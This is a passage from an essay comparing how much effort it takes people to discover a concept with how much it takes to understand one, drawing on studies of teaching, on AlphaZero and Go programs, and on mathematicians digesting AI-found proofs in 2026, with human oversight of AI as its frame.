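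Guided discovery, however, beat the alternatives, which included lectures, ready-made explanations and unaided discovery, by an average of 0.30. It worked best when learners got regular feedback or help at each stage (0.50), or had to explain the material themselves (0.36). Only asking them to come up with a rule or an answer worked slightly less well than other teaching. Guided discovery had no clear advantage over worked examples.

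Supporters of explicit instruction often cite the paper, but the blog post *Yes, actually* points out that the paper answers yes to the question in its title. Both halves of the result are compatible with the claim that understanding takes much less effort than discovery. A teacher who guides a discovery already knows the answer, chooses problems that lead to it and corrects wrong turns, so the learners search only a small part of what an original discoverer would have to. The result does affect how long a lesson should be, because if people learn more by explaining and practising than by listening, T has to include time for that.

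### Failing before the lesson

The most serious challenge to explaining concepts first is productive failure, a method in which learners attempt a problem before being taught the concept it requires. Kapur and Roll (2023), in *Productive Failure*, introduce the method using the standard deviation as an example.

Suppose two basketball players both average 10 points a game over five games. Ana scores 2, 8, 10, 12 and 18, while Ben scores 2, 2, 10, 18 and 18. Pupils who have never heard of the standard deviation have to invent a number that shows who is more consistent. Some will try the difference between the best and worst games, but that is 16 for both players, even though Ben is more erratic. Others will add up the differences from the average and get zero. The teacher then discusses these attempts and introduces the standard method, which squares the differences so that they can't cancel,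 averages them and takes the square root. This gives 5.2 for Ana and 7.2 for Ben. Pupils who have just seen their own differences add up to zero understand why the method squares them.

In 2021, Tanmay Sinha and Manu Kapur, who developed productive failure, combined 166 comparisons from 53 studies that compared trying problems before the lesson with having the lesson first. Students who tried problems first scored 0.36 standard deviations higher on tests of conceptual knowledge and of applying it to new problems, but the order made no difference on tests of carrying out the procedure. The advantage was larger, up to 0.58, in studies that followed the principles of productive failure closely, for example by building the lesson on the students' own failed solutions.

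The 0.36 may not be due only to the order of teaching, because in about half the comparisons the groups also differed in other ways, sometimes including their teachers. The paper's correction for publication bias raised the estimate to 0.87. Such corrections usually shrink an effect, and this one relied on the pattern of statistically significant results, so 0.36 seems the safer figure.

The best order also depends on the learners and the material. Children in the second to fifth grades did slightly better with the lesson first, and so did students learning general skills such as designing a fair experiment. Teaching first also worked better in two randomised experiments, with 64 and 71 participants. In the first experiment, the benefit was limited to problems like those in the lesson. It extended to unfamiliar problems in the second, which used material with more parts to keep in mind at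 once.

These results are compatible with the claim that concepts are much easier to learn than to discover. Both groups get the explanation, and students who try the problem first mostly fail to find the concept themselves. The two orders contain the same activities and take similar amounts of time, so T hardly changes. The results do count against the idea that a clear explanation is all a learner needs, because people who hear the explanation first can carry out the procedure just as well but seem to understand it less. An overseer might therefore do better to work on a problem for an hour before reading the AI's solution.

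### Passing a strategy on

Many people learn an idea from somebody who has only just learned it, and some ideas are lost this way. In *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*, Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) studied this problem with 3,450 participants in 20 populations, each with 12 generations of learners.

The task was to put six pictures into a hidden order. Participants could compare two pictures at a time, and the two swapped places if they were in the wrong order. Fewer comparisons earned a higher reward. One strategy, selection sort, compares all 15 pairs in a fixed sequence. A better one, gnome sort, compares neighbours. When two pictures swap, the participant keeps comparing the one that moved back with its next neighbour in that direction until a pair stays put, then returns to where the swaps began. At best,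 gnome sort takes only five comparisons.

Of the 150 people in the first generation, who worked alone, 20 used gnome sort. Later generations saw demonstrations and written descriptions from the generation before. In ten populations, people could see how well each possible teacher had done and choose among them, and gnome sort came to dominate in eight. In the other ten, where scores were hidden, the easier selection sort dominated in nine.

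Gnome sort was still difficult to learn. Of the people who had a high-scoring teacher, 64.9 per cent did not become high scorers themselves. The strategy survived because enough people learned it and the next generation chose to learn from them. Demonstrations also passed it on better than written descriptions did, much as the laser builders couldn't succeed from papers alone. In a separate test, people who worked alone for as many rounds as four generations combined did worse than the populations that could choose their teachers, but better than those that couldn't.

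Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, asked whether people would keep a better solution that came from a machine. Players moved through a network of six nodes, gaining or losing points on each of eight moves. People tend to avoid a path that begins with a big loss, even if it leads to larger gains. The researchers designed an algorithm with the opposite tendency and made it the second player in some chains of eight. Each player watched the previous player's moves for 15 seconds and then had 15 seconds to enter their own.

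The player immediately after the algorithm did better, but the improvement soon disappeared. Players copied moves less faithfully when the moves required a loss, which they were reluctant to take. They saw only one solution to each network, and nobody told them why it worked or when a loss is worth taking, so the experiment is better evidence about imitation than about explanation.

A larger experiment from the same research centre had a different outcome. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues recruited 1,155 people for *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025). They used networks in which the best strategy was always to accept three losses of 50 points early on, which opened up moves worth 400 points each. Someone who avoided losses could score at most 2,000 points in ten moves, while the best possible score was 2,650.

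The experiment had 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the first-generation players were machines, which had found the strategy by playing 20,000 rounds in about five minutes of training. Players in later generations could choose whom to learn from. For each of four networks, they watched that player's moves, repeated them and then tried the network alone.

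Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the strategy. In all 15 populations with machines, people learned it in the next generation, and in nine of those populations it persisted through every later generation. Players also succeeded on networks they hadn't seen, so they had learned more than a list of moves. In each generation after the machines, about 30 to 50 per cent of players described the strategy in writing.

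These figures allow a rough estimate of how much more time discovery takes than understanding. The median session lasted 13 minutes and 45 seconds, so the 600 people spent about 137 hours in total and made one discovery. If 40 per cent of learners come away able to state the strategy, producing one such learner takes about 34 minutes of participants' time. By this estimate, discovery took about 240 times as much time as understanding. The estimate depends on a single discovery, so the true ratio could easily be several times higher or lower. Some of the 600 also spent part of their session copying other people instead of searching.

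The researchers chose a task with a strategy that people would rarely discover but could learn. In pilot experiments, people found the simpler strategies without help, but couldn't learn or pass on strategies that needed long, precise sequences of moves. The final version was between these in difficulty. It shows that a machine can find a strategy that people almost never find but can learn in minutes, though the experiment doesn't measure how common such strategies are, because the researchers picked the task to have one.

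### AI as the teacher

The machines in those experiments only gave demonstrations, but AI tutors built on language models can also explain, answer questions and respond to mistakes. Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) tested one with 194 students in an introductory physics course at Harvard. One week, half the students had a lesson on surface tension in class while the other half studied it at home with the AI tutor. The following week, the groups swapped for a lesson on fluid flow.

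Students' median gain in test scores was more than twice as large with the AI tutor as in class. They typically spent 49 minutes with the tutor, compared with 60 minutes in class. The class was a demanding comparison because it used the kind of interactive teaching that had done far better than lectures in Hake's survey of physics courses. But students took the test straight after the lesson, so the experiment didn't measure how much they remembered later. The course team had also planned the lessons and given the tutor step-by-step solutions, so the AI was delivering an explanation that experts had largely prepared.

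Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that AI help can also reduce learning. Nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey reviewed mathematics topics with their teachers, practised on problems and then took an exam without help. During practice, one group had only their books and notes, a second could also use a chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third had a version of the chatbot that was given hints written by teachers and instructed not to give away the answer.

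The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent, but its users scored 17 per cent lower in the exam than pupils who never had it. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127 per cent and left exam scores about the same. Many pupils with the ordinary chatbot simply asked for answers, and they didn't realise they had learned less. The chatbot was also wrong about half the time. Today's models would make far fewer mistakes with school mathematics, but pupils could copy correct answers just as easily.

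If the researchers had measured only practice scores, both chatbots would have seemed to teach very well. Measuring what overseers have learned from an AI would likewise require testing them without its help.

In late 2025, Google and the tutoring company Eedi reported a trial that measured what pupils could do after receiving help. Tutors helped 165 pupils at five British secondary schools with mathematics problems by text message. Human tutors wrote some of the messages, and Google's LearnLM model drafted the others, which a human tutor checked before sending. Pupils helped by LearnLM solved the first problem of the next topic 66.2 per cent of the time, compared with 60.7 per cent for those helped by human tutors. The difference is modest, and the trial did not test the model teaching without supervision.

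AI tutors have also taught surgical skills on simulators. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, a review of this work, pooled four studies with 268 participants and found a small advantage for AI over expert teachers in ratings of skill, but with low certainty. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* covers three randomised trials. Students scored higher on performance with the AI tutor in one of them, and another found no significant difference. After one trial, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, 22 of the 23 students taught by AI would have preferred to learn from both. A simulator can measure every movement of an instrument and correct it at once, which is different from explaining an unfamiliar idea.

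### Familiar concepts and polished lessons

Nearly all these experiments used concepts that people had understood for decades or centuries and had already worked out how to teach. Klahr's lesson on fair experiments, for example, had been tested in earlier trials. It raised children's scores from 40 to 80 per cent in a 1999 study, and a later version for classrooms raised them from 30 to 96 per cent. The experiments therefore measure T after other people have put in E, the effort of making a good explanation.

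The learners also had the background they needed. Sweller and Cooper's pupils knew algebra, Kestin's students had passed the prerequisites for a Harvard physics course, and the network game required only adding up points. P, the effort of learning prerequisites, was therefore close to zero for all of them. None of these experiments tested learners who were missing several prerequisite concepts.

Discovery was artificially easy as well. The researchers knew there was something to find, chose materials that could reveal it and often told learners what to look for. Without that help, far fewer than 12 children in 52 might have worked out how to design a fair experiment. So the experiments understate the effort needed for both discovery and understanding, and we can't apply their ratios to a concept that no one has ever learned or taught.

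## Teaching people what machines have learned

Game-playing programs can supply concepts that nobody has taught before. Some learned without studying human games and now play far better than any person, so part of what they have learned may be new to people. Results are also easy to grade, since a strong program can score every move.

### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched the program for new concepts and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

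Each layer of AlphaZero's neural network turns a position into a list of numbers. In the two layers the researchers chose, the list has 16,384 entries. AlphaZero also looks ahead through possible continuations and chooses one line of play over the others. The researchers assumed that a concept behind such a choice corresponds to a list of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

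They looked for weights that score the preferred line higher than a rejected line at every step. Suppose a layer had only three numbers. After one move, the preferred line gives (4, 1, 7) and the rejected line (4, 3, 2). After two moves, they give (2, 6, 8) and (5, 6, 3). Weights of (0, 0, 1) score 7 against 2 and then 8 against 3, so they pass. Weights of (1, 1, 1) also pass, with 12 against 9 and then 16 against 14, but the method prefers the first list because its total weight is smaller. If v is the list of weights, and z⁺ and z⁻ are the numbers for the preferred and rejected lines after t moves, the method finds the v that minimises

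|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|, subject to v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ for every t.

(If a plan is meant to prevent something, the inequality is reversed.) This is a convex optimisation problem, so a computer improving its answer step by step can't get stuck on a second-best one. Keeping the total small leaves most weights at zero, which fits the researchers' definition of a concept as a unit of knowledge with nothing irrelevant in it.

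Many of the weight lists found this way capture familiar ideas or fit only a single position, so the researchers filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether another machine could learn the concept. For each candidate, they collected positions in which the concept accounted for AlphaZero's choice. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of these positions, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. Versions trained this way improved much more than versions trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

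It also compared teaching with discovery for machines. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, a pupil handled new positions of the same kind as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of training by self-play. A pass and a round take different amounts of work, so these figures don't give the ratio of work between teaching and discovery. The pupil also had the same kind of network as its teacher, an advantage no human pupil has.

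The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers fed positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games into the network and found the main patterns in the numbers each set produced. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed it more accurately than the same number of patterns from human games. This removed another 27.1 per cent, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters. The test compares a concept with the games people have played, which may not reflect everything they know. A grandmaster might know an idea but avoid it because it is risky against a human opponent.

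### Four grandmasters

The four players were current or former world champions. Each first solved four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, without feedback. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them or told them which puzzles belonged together. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, counting the first set twice. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

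| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

(The published table gives the last score as 7 of 15, but the gain it states, 6 percentage points, fits 7 of 16.)

In one puzzle, White has to decide where to put a bishop, and the grandmaster chose a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further forward, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to drive it away, and then retreats to the grandmaster's square. The position is now the same as if the bishop had gone there at once, except that Black's pawn has advanced and left the black king weaker. A few moves later, AlphaZero lets Black take its queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. It wins nothing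 back immediately and goes on developing its other pieces. White is better after this sacrifice, but would be lost if Black's pawn had not advanced.

The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. In another puzzle on the same concept, White sacrifices a pawn in front of the white king. The researchers loosely describe the concept as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, but they concede that it isn't clear exactly what the examples have in common. If the grandmaster did learn the concept, he or she could use it without being able to state it, and the researchers couldn't state it either.

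The evidence that the players learned these concepts is weak. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least 8 of the 10 changes would be rises about one time in 18. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but its counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3.

The study also had no control group. Players might have done better in the last phase because seeing AlphaZero's solutions had led them to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think the effect is weaker in players at this level, who look for non-obvious ideas anyway. A group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's play in random positions could have served as a control, just as the researchers had used machines trained on random positions. The puzzles before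 and after the lesson were also different. The researchers divided them at random, but one easy puzzle in a set of four makes a large difference to the score.

A convincing version would need many more players. If practice alone raised scores from 25 to 35 per cent and the lesson raised them to 46 per cent, a study would need about 300 puzzle attempts in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Even if every attempt were independent, that would take 26 players per group with 12 puzzles each, which is more players than there are living world champions.

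*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that players sometimes named AlphaZero's move and then rejected it. They could evidently think of the move but lacked a reason to prefer it. Some of the improvement in their scores may therefore have come from trusting an idea they already had, which is closer to judging a concept than to acquiring one.

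Even a perfect score wouldn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people can learn, because the researchers chose concepts that a student network had already learned. Other knowledge may be harder to teach. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network other than AlphaZero that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in its deeper layers. This suggests that the deeper layers don't follow human concepts closely, though a concept unlike existing ones can still be learnable.

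### Go after AlphaGo

Go players have had much longer to learn from machines. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. Move 37 of the second game, which AlphaGo played, is now famous. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human choosing it at 1 in 10,000. Strong programs of the same kind became publicly available the following year, and professionals began to study with them.

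Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate the chance of winning after each move and after the move the program would have chosen. A smaller gap meant a better human move. Players began to make significantly better moves after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had tried before in the same situation, and these new moves were more often good than before.

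*Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite players, describes similar research by Choi and colleagues. Move quality was fairly stable until early 2017, then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year. It levelled off less than two years after the release, about two points above where it started. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

Military service in South Korea provided a comparison group that helps rule out other changes in 2017 as the cause. Professionals serving in the army had no access to the new programs, and their play did not improve significantly, while their peers' play did. The comparison supports the explanation but doesn't settle it, because there can't have been many such players and soldiers presumably have less time for Go.

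None of this shows whether players understood the new moves or memorised them. A game of Go usually begins from an empty board, so players can memorise openings in advance. Brinkmann and colleagues note that human moves have matched those of such programs much more often since 2017, and suggest that people are copying the programs. Even a move that no one has played before may come from a program that the player used at home.

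The essayist Henrik Karlsson cites an estimate by Shin and colleagues that tries to separate memorisation from understanding. About 40 per cent of the improvement came from moves that players could have memorised from a program. The remaining 60 per cent came from moves that differed from the program's choice but were better than the moves players used to make. Memory alone seems unlikely to explain this, but 60 per cent is probably an upper limit on the share due to understanding, because a player may remember the program's second choice or reach an easier position through a memorised opening.

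A clearer example comes from a program that Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. After more than a million games, it found that KataGo often fails to protect its stones when they form a ring and the opponent surrounds them. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked with the team, learned the strategy and in 2023 won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, without computer help during play. The idea can be stated in one sentence, but Pelrine had to adapt it to each new game, so he was using a concept that a machine had discovered.

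Access to a better player doesn't always help as much. *Computers and chess masters* analysed 11.6 million decisions by elite chess players and found steady improvement over four decades, but no significant effect so far from the neural-network engines that followed AlphaZero. Chess players had already been training with superhuman programs for about twenty years, so they may have had less left to learn than Go players did in 2017.

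Go players remain far behind the programs they learn from. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no person has reached an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, reached 5,185. With a gap that large, the weaker player should expect to win about one game in 1,600. Professionals have improved through years of daily study, but they still cannot play as the programs do. Part of the difference is calculation, which lessons cannot transfer.

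### Better than studying the data alone

The AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a criterion in 1988 that addresses the missing control group. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains his three grades of learning program. A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner must also teach what it has learned to people, who must then perform better than they would have by studying the data themselves.

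Researchers measure this by splitting people at random into two groups. One group studies examples, and the other studies the machine's explanation of what it learned from those examples. Both then answer new questions without looking back. The explanatory effect is

E_ex = average score with the explanation − average score from examples alone.

If E_ex is positive, the explanation helped. It can also be negative, in which case people would have been better off without it.

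Stephen Muggleton, Ute Schmid and colleagues carried out the first experimental demonstration in 2018. They used inductive logic programming, a method that learns rules as short logical statements people can read. The concept was relational, meaning that it depends on how things are connected, as "grandparent" depends on two parent-child links. Participants couldn't reliably work out the concept from examples, but they could apply the definition the program had learned to new cases. From this very small-scale example, Muggleton and colleagues concluded that some relational concepts are hard for people to acquire but easy to understand once someone supplies an abstract explanation.

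The same group then found that some explanations did harm (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020, *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*). They used a disguised version of noughts and crosses, called the Island Game, because most people already play the original well. Two players take turns occupying nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. Each territory corresponds to a square on the usual grid, and each island or resource to a line, but the layout hides the resemblance.

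A program learned how to win in one, two or three moves. Its rules use pairs, meaning two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. A player can win in two moves with a move that gives them two pairs and leaves the opponent with none, since the opponent can block only one pair. A player can win in three by making one pair, which the opponent has to block, if the player can then make two pairs on the next turn. The two-move rule takes two lines in the program's notation, and the three-move rule takes five and also relies on the two-move rule.

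Participants answered 15 questions before training and rotated or reflected versions of the same 15 afterwards. During training, everyone learned what a pair was and saw the right answers, and one group also saw explanations in words and pictures. People who saw explanations that met two conditions scored significantly higher than people who saw only the answers. People whose explanations did not meet those conditions scored significantly lower than the answers-only group.

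The first condition is that the rule mustn't be too complex to take in. Ai and colleagues estimate this by counting the rules a learner might have to consider. With four patterns for a line, five symbols and two conditions per line, there are 4 × 5³, or 500, possible lines, so a two-line rule is one of 250,000 and a five-line rule is one of about 31 trillion. This is a doubtful model of someone who has just read the rule, because they don't need to search for it. But people who can't remember a whole rule may apply half of it, which could be worse than relying on their own judgment.

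The second condition is that following the rule must take less mental work than solving the problem directly. The researchers measure this work by counting the symbols a person must keep track of. A noughts-and-crosses board counts as 10, nine for its squares and one for the board itself, and working out a single legal move counts as 34. The notion of a pair reduces the total because a player can count pairs instead of imagining each reply. An explanation that is correct and easy to read is still no use if it doesn't reduce this work.

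In a later study, the group broke an explanation into a sequence of steps and helped people rediscover merge sort, an efficient way to sort a list. For each of these experiments on games and sorting, experts wrote templates that turned the program's rules into English. Writing the templates is part of E, the effort of making an explanation, and the experts had to repeat it for every new subject.

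Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tried to automate this teaching with language models. Participants had to find one faulty gate in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best strategy is to choose a test that splits the suspect gates in half. With eight suspect gates, a test that separates four from four yields one bit of information, while one that separates one from seven yields 0.54 bits on average. After lessons on circuits, participants also had to find a blockage in water pipes and a number in an ordered list, where the same strategy works.

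A logic program learned the strategy, and language models including DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet explained it in plain English. Other AI models rated these explanations above the experts' templates from the earlier studies. The researchers checked the top-rated explanations before using them and found that some were critically wrong because they ignored how the circuit was connected.

Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 practised without explanations, 62 read the language models' explanations and 42 read short ones by an expert. The groups didn't differ significantly on any of the three tasks. Among the 56 people who had done well on their first question, those who read the expert's explanations did about one standard deviation better on circuits than either of the other groups. That comparison was exploratory and had fewer than 20 people per group on average, so it needs repeating.

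The expert had stated the central rule briefly, but the models wrote longer, better-organised texts. Ai and colleagues suggest that reading these texts took more effort than it saved. Today's models are much more capable, and one told to write two sentences might well match the expert. But the AI judges had rated the longer explanations higher, so nobody relying on those ratings would have had a reason to shorten them. Anyone who trains a model to explain things by rewarding what another model rates highly could run into the same problem.

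### New words and conversation

The grandmasters learned from examples partly because nobody had words for the concepts. In one puzzle, most players would attack Black's exposed king with a rook, but AlphaZero withdraws its queen and regroups on the other side of the board. The researchers' rough label for the concept is "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", which would fit many games. They point out that describing a new concept in existing words will make it sound like an old one, and that a truly new concept may need a new term.

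John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim make this case for AI in general in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). Like Wentworth, they think people and machines divide the world into different concepts, and they conclude that each needs new words for the other's. A good word should be usable in many situations and still convey something precise.

Their method teaches an invented word to a language model, which represents each word as a list of numbers. The researchers add a list for the new word and adjust only those numbers. They showed that one such word could control the length of a model's answers and that another could make its answers more varied. In both cases the model learned a word for an idea people already had, whereas an overseer needs to learn the model's ideas.

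Hewitt, Kim and colleagues went further later that year in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. After training a model on a new word, they asked it what the word meant. They then gave a model this description in place of the word and measured whether the same behaviour followed. Some descriptions that passed included what the researchers call machine-only synonyms, words that seem unrelated to people but have a similar effect on a model. A description can therefore pass the test without teaching a human reader anything.

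Neither paper tested whether a person can learn a machine's concept through a new word. The 2018 experiments with logic programs give some reason to think words matter, since unnamed concepts in a program affected how well people understood it, separately from its complexity. A name can also shorten every later explanation, as the definition of an inductive set did in Boolos's proof. But someone who hears a new word still has to learn what it refers to, and if the concept is hard to define, this may again require studying examples. The number of examples needed depends on which concepts the learner already considers possible, as the teaching dimension does.

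Conversation might help with this, because a teacher can find out which wrong idea the learner has formed. Schut and colleagues gave the grandmasters fixed lines of play, but they suggest that future pupils could try their own moves and see AlphaZero's replies. A player who preferred the natural bishop move could then see what happens when Black's pawn stays where it is.

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues describe a hypothetical chess lesson that ends with an examiner testing the pupil on new positions. They call the general approach agentic interpretability. The model estimates what the user knows and adapts its explanations, while the user learns how the model works. The model actively helps in this process, whereas most research on the inner workings of AI treats it as a passive object to analyze. The model's success depends on how much the user learns.

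They acknowledge that a conversation covers only what the user and the model happen to discuss, so it may leave out something important. The approach also depends on a cooperative model, and they consider it less suitable for high-stakes safety work with a model that might be deceptive. Such work includes some of the cases in which an overseer would most want to understand an AI's concepts.

Evaluation is also hard, because the explanation changes with the user's replies. Two people who start with the same question may receive different explanations, and researchers can't rerun a conversation on a fixed dataset as they would an ordinary benchmark. Kim and colleagues discuss proxy measures that would make testing easier. Relying on them is risky, since the AI judges' ratings in the circuit experiment failed to predict what people learned.

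Their paper is a proposal and includes no trial with human learners. The AI tutor in the Harvard physics course worked from explanations that experts had prepared, but no expert can prepare a lesson or write an exam on a concept that only a machine has. In chess, AlphaZero's moves can serve as the answer key because it is known to play well, but in most other subjects an examiner would also have to find out whether the machine's concept is any good.

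## AI proofs of 2026: checked quickly, understood at different speeds

In mathematics, a computer can often determine whether a machine's result is correct, so people can concentrate on understanding it. During 2026, AI systems solved a series of famous open problems, and mathematicians then had to understand the solutions. The dates on which each result appeared, passed its checks and was first explained give a rough idea of how long understanding takes, though they measure calendar days rather than hours of study.

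### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant at a point measures how much the map stretches or squeezes space nearby. If the determinant isn't zero, neighbouring points go to different places, so we can undo the map near that point. According to the Jacobian conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the original everywhere.

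By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that this is false for three or more variables. Writing u for 1 + xy, the map sends (x, y, z) to the three numbers

u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy),

y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),

2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. But the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse.

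Anyone who knows school algebra can check the three points. At the second one, for example, u is −1/2, and the first number comes to −13/16 + 9/16, or −1/4. Checking the determinant takes some routine calculus.

The check doesn't show why such a map exists. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, explained how surprising its existence is in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog, What's new. The determinant of a map like this could contain terms up to degree 18, which gives it 1,329 coefficients besides the constant, and all of them must be zero. (Tao's post has 1,299, apparently a slip.) The map has only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 for each of its three polynomials. Tao concluded that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

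In a post on 21 July, Tao described the counterexample as recent. Other mathematicians had already explained it geometrically. Tao rewrote their explanation as an exercise for himself, using little algebraic geometry and as few "miracles" as he could. He calls this kind of work digestion, meaning coming to understand a proof and building it into one's own thinking.

The explanation starts by multiplying a linear polynomial, as + bt, by a quadratic one, cs² + dst + et², to get a cubic. Most cubics split into three linear factors, and any of the three can be the linear polynomial, with the other two multiplying to give the quadratic. So three different pairs have the same product, and someone who sees only the cubic can't tell which pair it came from.

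Now suppose we know the pair and change it slightly. The three roots of the cubic each move only a little, so we can still tell which one belongs to the linear polynomial, as long as the linear polynomial and the quadratic didn't share a root. Multiplication is therefore reversible near each such pair but not overall, as a counterexample has to be.

What remains is to get from five coefficients down to three variables. Doubling the linear polynomial and halving the quadratic doesn't change their product, so Tao fixes the scale by requiring that

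a²e − abd + cb² = 1.

The left side is zero only when the two polynomials share a root, so the equation also rules out the troublesome pairs. He then keeps only pairs whose product has an s²t coefficient of 1, which means ad + bc = 1. These two equations on five coefficients leave a three-dimensional set of pairs.

With this in hand, the three mysterious points turn out to be the three ways of splitting one cubic, s²t − ¼t³:

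t × (s² − ¼t²)

(s − ½t) × (st + ½t²)

(−s − ½t) × (−st + ½t²).

A reader can now produce as many such triples as they like by choosing other cubics, which they would not have learned to do from the check alone.

One step still puzzled Tao. The pairs that satisfy both equations form a curved three-dimensional shape inside a five-dimensional space, and the counterexample needs polynomial formulas that flatten this shape into ordinary three-dimensional space and back again. Up to symmetry, there are three kinds of slice he could have taken, and the formulas exist for only one. Tao proves that it works by direct calculation, but he writes that he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it. He can follow the step and judge it sound, and still can't say why it had to succeed. (He also discussed the problem with an AI chatbot and had it confirm several calculations, so a machine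 helped with the explanation as well as the discovery.)

### Results that people could extend

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Placing the points in a row, one unit apart, gives n − 1 pairs, and a suitable grid gives slightly more. Erdős conjectured that for any fixed exponent above 1, even 1.0001, the maximum number of pairs would be less than n raised to that exponent once n was large enough.

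An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. In *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that his former student Lijie Chen simply gave the model the problem. It produced a several-page argument, which experts checked and found correct. The argument uses algebraic number theory to build arrangements with about n to the power 1 + ε pairs, where ε is roughly 10⁻³⁸.

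The excess is too small to notice in practice. Leaving out constant factors, n to the power ε doesn't reach 2 until n has about 3 × 10³⁷ digits. But shortly afterwards the mathematician Will Sawin improved the exponent to about 1.014. With that exponent, the excess reaches a factor of 2 at around 3 × 10²¹ points. Aaronson then updated his post to report that Sawin and others had refuted a 1970s conjecture by Erdős and Endre Szemerédi about sums and products of numbers. People did almost all the work on that refutation, but the AI's disproof had directly inspired them. They had reached the highest level of understanding, extending an idea, very soon after a machine produced it.

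They had unusually good help, and some of them already had the prerequisites. OpenAI published a companion paper in which Timothy Gowers, Noga Alon, Sawin and other experts discussed the result and how the model reached it, which these experts could trace in its chain of thought. Aaronson points out that hardly any specialists in this kind of geometry know enough algebraic number theory to have found the construction. A geometer without that background would need far longer to understand the same few pages.

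On 2 December, Anthropic posted another short result, a five-page paper on the invariant subspace problem signed by its model Claude. The problem is whether every well-behaved linear transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of the space to itself, as a rotation of ordinary space does with its axis. The paper constructs a transformation that doesn't. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), an article in Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and a formal version passed computer checks. A specialist can read five pages closely, but the Jacobian map takes up only three lines and was still baffling without Tao's account.

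### Fluids and a weaker Riemann result

Longer arguments took more work before anyone could explain them to others. The Euler equations describe a fluid without friction, and the Navier–Stokes equations add friction. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow under either set of equations can blow up, meaning that some quantity in it becomes infinite after a finite time.

On 8 September, Tao (2026) reported on Mastodon that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had constructed blowups for several fluid equations, including the three-dimensional Euler equations, with a smooth external force. AI had contributed a good deal to the arguments, and Lean had checked them. The two mathematicians had spent several weeks reworking the arguments into an acceptable form, and outside events forced them to publish well before they had planned.

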